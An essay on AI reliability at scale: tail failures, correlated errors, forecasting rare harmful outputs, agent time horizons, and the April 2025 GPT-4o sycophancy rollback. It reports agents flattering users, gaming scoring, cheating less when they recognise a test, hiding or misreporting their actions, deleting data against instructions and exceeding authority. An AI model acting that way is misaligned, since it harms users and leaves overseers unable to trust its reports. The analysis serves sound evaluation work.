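If a system fails once in a million uses, no practical interview test will reveal it. Even across all 1,023 of Jones and Bergen's games, the chance of seeing one such failure would have been about 0.1%. But if people use the system a billion times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day, because

expected failures = number of uses × failure rate.

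A billion uses is a realistic number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

| Failure rate | Chance of any failure in 1,000 test conversations | Failures a day at a million uses | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 10,000 | 10 million |
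| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | one every three years or so | 1 |

The last two rows describe tail failures, which are so rare that a test is unlikely to reveal them, but they will occur in large-scale use. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion conversations without a failure.

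### Severity

An expected count gives every failure equal weight, but a few failures may do most of the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model rated 41% of the complaints negligible, 38% minor, 17% significant and 3.4% severe, which means irreversible or critical harm.

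Suppose failures at each level are ten times as harmful as those at the level below. The 3.4% of failures that are severe would then account for about 61% of the harm. If an update halved the number of failures at the three lower levels but doubled the number of severe ones, total failures would fall by 45% but total harm would rise by 42%.

The tenfold steps are only an illustration, and nobody has verified the complaints. People probably post about a disaster more often than about a nuisance, so the true share of severe failures may be lower. The complaints also don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses they came from. But they suggest that one overall failure rate is a poor guide to harm. A tester who cares about severe failures needs to run enough trials to find them, and they may be thousands of times rarer than failures in general.

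### Copies that fail together

The expected number of failures is the same whether or not they are independent, but their spread over time can be very different. If each of a billion daily uses has its own one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 19 days in 20 will have between 940 and 1,060 failures. Another system might work perfectly except on one day in a thousand, when a flaw spoils 0.1% of its uses. It also averages 1,000 failures a day, but they all happen on the bad days, a million at a time, and a test on any other day would find none.

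Software is prone to making the same mistake in many places at once, because every copy of a model shares what the model learned in training, including its errors. If one copy misreads a new tax form, the others probably will too, whereas a thousand clerks would each make a different set of mistakes.

Shared flaws also weaken the usual remedy of having a second system check the first. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, both will miss the same error 0.01% of the time, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, both will miss it 1% of the time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. They warn that multiplying the reliabilities of such agents as if they were independent gives the wrong answer.

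### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they all got the same default personality.

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and received them.

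OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not prevent this. Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend long sessions talking to each new model, thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version on the strength of the test results and the users' response, despite the expert testers' unease.

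The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This failure must have been common rather than rare, since users noticed it within a weekend. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because it would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked the new version. The people who came closest to catching the problem had talked to the model at length, which is a point in favour of interviews. But an impression that something is off is not an estimate of how often the problem will occur or how much harm it will do.

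By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let problems of personality, reliability and deception block a launch even when the metrics looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting volunteers try some versions early.

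### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

For failures that developers do know how to define, they can get more out of a test than a count of failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested. (This is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the Jones of the Turing-test experiments.)

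The method relies on variation in a model's replies. A model may refuse a dangerous request a hundred times in a row and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A test that records only whether the model refused treats a query with a probability of one in 10,000 the same as one with a probability of one in a billion.

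The forecast takes six steps:

1. Collect a set of test queries, say 1,000, of the same kind as those in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of all the test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
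5. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The score there, −(ln n + b)/a, is the one that about one query in n should reach.
6. Convert that score back into a probability.

Suppose that the tenth-worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst has one of 10^−4. The tenth-worst marks the top 1% and the worst marks the top 0.1%, so a tenfold increase in rarity cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in step 4 means that every further tenfold increase cuts it by another third. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The model would almost always refuse even the worst query in the test, but someone who repeated the worst query in deployment a few dozen times would probably get an answer.

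The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this kind of plot. The theory doesn't guarantee that language models follow the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues argue for it informally and then check it against data.

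Their main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries that tried to extract the instructions. Sampling thousands of replies to every query would have taken too much computation, so they mostly used the tested model's word probabilities to calculate the probability of one harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

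Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did worse. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

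Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply if each query gets a single answer. This is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

and it can be high even when every p is small. In a smaller experiment they sampled actual replies, looked for a key word anywhere in them, and correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. As they point out, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do.

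The longest extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would cover a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has checked. The slope is estimated from ten points, and any error in it makes the forecast less accurate the further the line is extended.

The method also assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Deployment queries can change, because attackers switch approaches when one fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model. A developer has to specify an unwanted behaviour before measuring its probability, so OpenAI couldn't have used this method to forecast the rate of sycophancy in April 2025 without a test for it.

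### Sampling from a model made unsafe

Angell and colleagues worked on the compute-intensive second step, estimating a small elicitation probability without sampling tens of thousands of replies. They first showed why testing only one reply per request is misleading. They gave five small, publicly available models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks in the wording. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, were 0.3% and 18%.

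Their solution is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, take samples from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. A harmful reply x counts as

(probability of x in the original model) / (probability of x in the unsafe version).

Suppose the unsafe version produces harmful replies 20% of the time, and each of those replies is 10,000 times less likely in the original. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful reply, so the estimated rate for the original is 0.002%. Ordinary sampling from the original would need about 150,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful reply.

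The method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering, and they used another language model to judge which replies were harmful.

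Angell and colleagues also used this method to measure how much the wording of a request matters, by having another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes. With the most effective paraphrase, the chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen with the next user, who will word the question differently. Estimates for many wordings are more useful, because results from 30% of the paraphrased requests reliably predicted the worst result among the other 70%.

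### How often agents cheat

Some failures are common enough that testers can measure them without extrapolation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, told to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

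| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected cases in a million such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 |

The best model cheats about eighty times less often than the worst, but a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 100 tasks like these would still have about a 55% chance of getting at least one dishonest result.

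The last column is an illustration, not a forecast, because the test scenarios leave room for cheating and many real tasks may not. If only one real task in a thousand leaves room for cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about eight tasks in a million, which is still 8,000 a day at a billion tasks a day. The rates are also uncertain because the test is small. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12,000 to 78,000 cases in a million.

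Other evidence suggests that tests can understate cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. When a line was added to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, multiplying its cheating rate on the test by the number of real uses will underestimate how often it cheats in real use.

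Testers can also miss cases. All five leading models cheated in a set of British government cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and most did not acknowledge wrongdoing when asked afterwards. The AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

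### What no feasible test can show

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models. Civil aviation rules require that a critical system fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can establish such a rate. By the rule of three, establishing it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies of the system running day and night.

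They also considered a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each decision. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could together be very reliable. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently takes as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save. The problem is much worse for copies of one language model, because nobody tried to make them different.

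Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If observers start with no opinion about a system and it then runs for t hours without failing, they should give it about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. After a thousand failure-free hours, they should give it only about a one in a thousand chance of running a further million without failing. Anyone who is confident that it will must be basing nearly all of that confidence on something other than the thousand-hour record.

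Evidence of reliability can also come from sources such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, or long experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these could together justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. There is less of this evidence for a language model than for an aircraft's control software, because nobody can write a full specification of a good reply.

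### From a driving test to 127 million miles

Society does trust people's lives to one very short test, the driving test. It may involve about forty minutes on the road, or about 20 miles at 30 miles an hour. As a sample, 20 miles without a crash is almost worthless, because it only rules out crashing more than about once every seven miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles.

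A driving test works because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. A learner who can handle a busy junction can almost certainly recognise a child on a bicycle, and doesn't want to die. The licence also covers only one driver, whose bad habits affect only one car. A company that puts the same software into 100,000 cars can't rely on either safeguard, so it needs evidence from the road.

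Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its cars would have to drive

−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and measuring the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion. Claims about commoner events need much less driving. For injuries, 3.9 million clean miles would be enough.

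By the end of September 2025, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered about 127 million miles on real roads with nobody at the wheel. By the company's own analysis, they had been in roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. This is strong evidence of dependability that no interview or driving test could have supplied. It doesn't settle the question of deaths, because even a record with no deaths over that distance would be compatible with a rate of 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

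Driving is unusually well suited to this kind of proof. A serious crash is hard to overlook, the company knows how many miles its cars have driven, and there are good crash figures for human drivers. Pan and colleagues note that developers of most other AI systems rarely record how much use produced a given number of failures, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

### Catching failures after release

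Developers can also accept that testing will miss some failures, watch the system in use and fix it quickly. A flaw that causes 1,000 failures a day will cause 365,000 in a year if nobody notices it, but only 4,000 if the developer fixes it in four days, which is about how long OpenAI took to withdraw the GPT-4o update. Heavy use even becomes an advantage, because at a billion uses a day, the three billion trials that testers could never run take place every three days.

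This reply is right about many failures, including some serious ones. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case on it. But monitoring only works if somebody recognises the failure. Four out of five failed attempts in the Thinkingbox tests ended with changed records and a proper closing message, and users of the sycophantic GPT-4o gave it a thumbs-up. If people report one failure in a hundred, a flaw that occurs 1,000 times a day produces ten complaints, which are easy to lose among thousands of others.

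Automated monitors can check every use, but at this scale they raise many false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches all 1,000 daily failures and wrongly flags 1% of a billion good results. Its operators will get about ten million alarms a day, and only one in 10,000 will be real. A second, more careful check can narrow down the alarms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, and the second found four incidents, including one that an earlier search had missed.

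Correction also comes too late when the harm is irreversible. An apology and a refund will make up for most wrong answers about a hotel booking, but not for a wrong drug dose. When all copies of a system share a flaw, it can cause failures everywhere before the first report arrives.

Failures can also spread between agents even after they are caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. To contain a failure in such a group, a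 developer would have to catch it and also keep the other agents from seeing it.

Each correction also produces a new version of the system. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same, so changing a prompt, tool or model requires retesting the affected parts. A developer who updates a model every month can fix known flaws quickly, but no version stays in use long enough to build a track record like an aircraft's.

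## Acting alone for hours or days

In a two-hour Turing test, the machine waits for each message from the judge and then answers it. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, two hours would hold about 230 messages, but the judge would mostly decide where the conversation went. A poor answer to message 40 might lead the judge to vote against the machine, but it wouldn't usually make message 41 harder to answer.

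Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system over a weekend. Nobody tells the agent what to do next, so it must make hundreds of decisions itself, and its actions change the records. If it misreads a column of dates on Friday night, it will be working with wrong dates on Saturday, and nobody else is there to notice. It may find a password that would speed up the job but which it has no permission to use. On Sunday it wipes the old system, and after that any mistake in the copy is permanent. An interviewer can ask how the agent would handle all this, and a sensible answer is some evidence of how it would act, but the interviewer won't see the agent do the work.

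A long task also differs from a long series of short ones. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. The paper does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. By that standard, a two-hour interview is mostly a series of short tasks, although the machine has to remember the earlier ones.

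### Compounding errors

In the simplest model, a long task has n steps. Each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^n, the same formula as for succeeding at one task n times in a row.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

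An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If it gets 99.9% right, it will finish a 1,000-step task about as often. In an interview of 230 messages, a machine that makes a mistake in 1% of its replies will make two or three, and one that makes a mistake in 0.1% will most likely make none. A judge would struggle to notice this improvement, because human witnesses make a few mistakes too.

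### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count, because one agent may write a whole program in a single step while another writes it line by line. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and reported that the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months.

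The researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for their data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive element decays with time, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the agent's half-life. On a task of length t,

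chance of success = 0.5^(t / T50).

To find the horizon at some other success rate p, set the left side equal to p and take logarithms:

horizon at p = T50 × (ln p / ln 0.5).

For 80%, the ratio of logarithms is 0.223 / 0.693, or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, the ratio is 0.01005 / 0.693, or about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of twelve-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take a little under four hours, 99% of ten-minute tasks and 99.9% of one-minute tasks.

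The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by continuing. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first rather than a third, but the difference is within the margin of error.

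### METR's measurements

To measure a horizon, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead. The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Staff review the runs for cheating, fit a curve relating the chance of success to human time, and find the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%. The result describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

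Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a month or so earlier that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but soon came to think that was much too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR first published a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, then corrected an error in its calculations.

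The interval is wide because the model succeeded at nearly everything, and it is hard to fit a curve without failures. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that it needed longer tasks, and from May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software, and the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

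METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On Ord's model, AI can finish tasks of a given length 99% of the time about six doublings after it can finish them 50% of the time. That gap was nearly four years at the 2025 pace and is less than two years at the current pace.

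Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Errors in human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

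Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for machines. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

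### From test tasks to office work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

*Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running models. An agent that completes about half of three-hour tasks has a time horizon much shorter than a working week.

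The gap looks wider at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated 80% horizons from data released by OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, they were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

These ratios probably overstate the difference in skill. If a fifth of the requests that employees make are impossible, no agent can succeed 80% of the time at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis. The long figures are also extrapolated from models' general scores, so part of the gap could come from the extrapolation. But some of the requests a company delegates will be impossible, and an agent working alone has to recognise them and stop.

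METR's November update also included tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

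### Whether the hazard is constant

Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T50)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI agents, and significantly below 1 for every model he tested.

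This curve predicts higher success rates than the constant-hazard model on very long tasks and lower rates on short ones. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 6%. But its 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is twelve hours, the 99% horizon is 37 seconds instead of ten minutes.

METR's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar pattern, with an 80% horizon about a fourteenth as long as the 50% horizon, far less than a third.

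Nobody knows which curve is right at a 99% success rate. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", which is a problem because much useful work needs at least that success rate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

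People seem to do relatively well on long tasks. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. If the hazard were constant, the twelve-hour figure would be about 0.4%. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives, but twelve hours is eight.) Hamilton's k for people is 0.37. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, as Ord suggested, or the data may mix people of different ability.

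Mixing easy and hard tasks causes a deeper problem, because it can make an agent look steadier the longer it works even when its hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. The agent will complete 93% of the easy one-hour tasks and 2% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. For two-hour tasks, it will complete 44% overall. If every task had the same constant hazard, the success rate would have fallen from 47% to 22%.

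Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. When a curve like METR's is shallow enough, as it is for most agents, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Better measurements of the same curve can't determine which it is.

Repeated runs can help by showing how much tasks differ. METR reports that, of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If tasks differed only in difficulty and each had a constant hazard, requiring four successes in a row would cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis in which the horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.3. Under Zhao's model, this implies that the hazard rises as a task goes on, whereas Hamilton's curve at first seems to suggest that it falls.

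Even this conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple sums, where each result feeds into the next. The first 24 steps were identical whether the chain had 24 steps or 48. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got all 24 right in 87% of runs on the short chain but only 72% on the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

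Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and larger models may do better. But the experiments show that an agent can fail at a step because it is part of a longer job, even when the agent can do that step on its own. A tester who checks each step separately, as a Turing test judge does with questions, would miss these failures.

### Recovering from mistakes

In the p^n model, a single mistake fails the whole task. But programmers often make mistakes and still finish their programs, because they run the code, see it fail and fix it.

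Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a fraction e of its steps, and notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do any damage. If an unrepaired mistake still ruins the task, the chance of success is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

If the agent makes mistakes in 1% of steps and repairs none, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it completes 90% of those tasks, and its success rate falls to 37% only when tasks are ten times as long. Repairing that many mistakes has the same effect on success as making a tenth as many, and may be easier to achieve.

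An agent can notice its mistakes more easily in some kinds of work, such as programming, where a crash is an obvious sign of an error. A wrong date in a customer's record produces no such sign, and most failed attempts in the Thinkingbox tests also ended without an error message.

Irreversible mistakes limit how much recovery can help. If one mistake in twenty is irreversible and the agent repairs all the others, its failure rate is still 0.05% per step. It completes 95% of 100-step tasks but only 61% of 1,000-step ones. An agent working alone for days therefore needs to recognise irreversible steps in advance and take precautions, such as keeping the old records until someone has checked the new ones. An interview can't test this well, because nearly everything in a conversation can be taken back.

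Mistakes can also cause further mistakes, so the p^n model overestimates reliability. Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by the start-up Andon Labs, has a language model run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. The language model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has the simple tasks of finding suppliers by email, ordering stock and setting prices.

Across five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model finished with $476 and had sold nothing. It acted as though an order had arrived before it was due, failed to stock the machine and decided that the business had collapsed. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. All the models had runs that went wrong in similar ways, and they rarely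 recovered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, so the averages are a poor guide to current agents. The variation between runs is more instructive, because someone who watched only the good runs would have seen a competent shopkeeper that beat the human. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so it isn't clear that a larger memory would have prevented them.

### Agents that exceed their authority

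An agent can complete its task and still do something its user never allowed. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make any changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

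The immediate cause was that the agent could change live data, with only a written instruction to prevent it. The user was lucky that the deletion was reversible, but he would still have lost the data if he had believed the agent's report. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one, so the safety of the live data no longer depended on the agent following instructions.

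Rabanser and colleagues cite this case along with a purchase by OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without first getting the required confirmation. The loss was trivial, but an agent that skips the same step when ordering for a factory could do real damage. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would get a good average.

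More capable agents have more ways to exceed their authority, especially when a task turns out to be very hard. After a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases.

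That is a big improvement on a serious failure within one generation of models. But if the test had 100 cases, the true failure rate on cases like them could still be 3%. OpenAI also wrote the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result is strongest for that kind of overreach. The later GPT-6.2 Astra still cheated occasionally in Gray Swan's broader tests.

A Turing test offers few chances to see such behaviour, because the witness has no tools, no permissions to exceed and no access to other people's property.

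### Ng's test of several days' work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has proposed replacing the Turing test with a "Turing-AGI Test" of the ability to do work. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

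Ng keeps the best feature of Turing's game, which is that the judge can choose any subject, making it hard for developers to prepare. He no longer requires a candidate to seem human, so it gains nothing by imitating human typing errors, which he says helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize.

The test also covers much of what acting requires beyond talking. The candidate has to decide what to do next, use tools, learn procedures and deal with the results of its earlier decisions for days. If it forgets on Wednesday what the trainer said on Monday, the judge can see the effect on its work.

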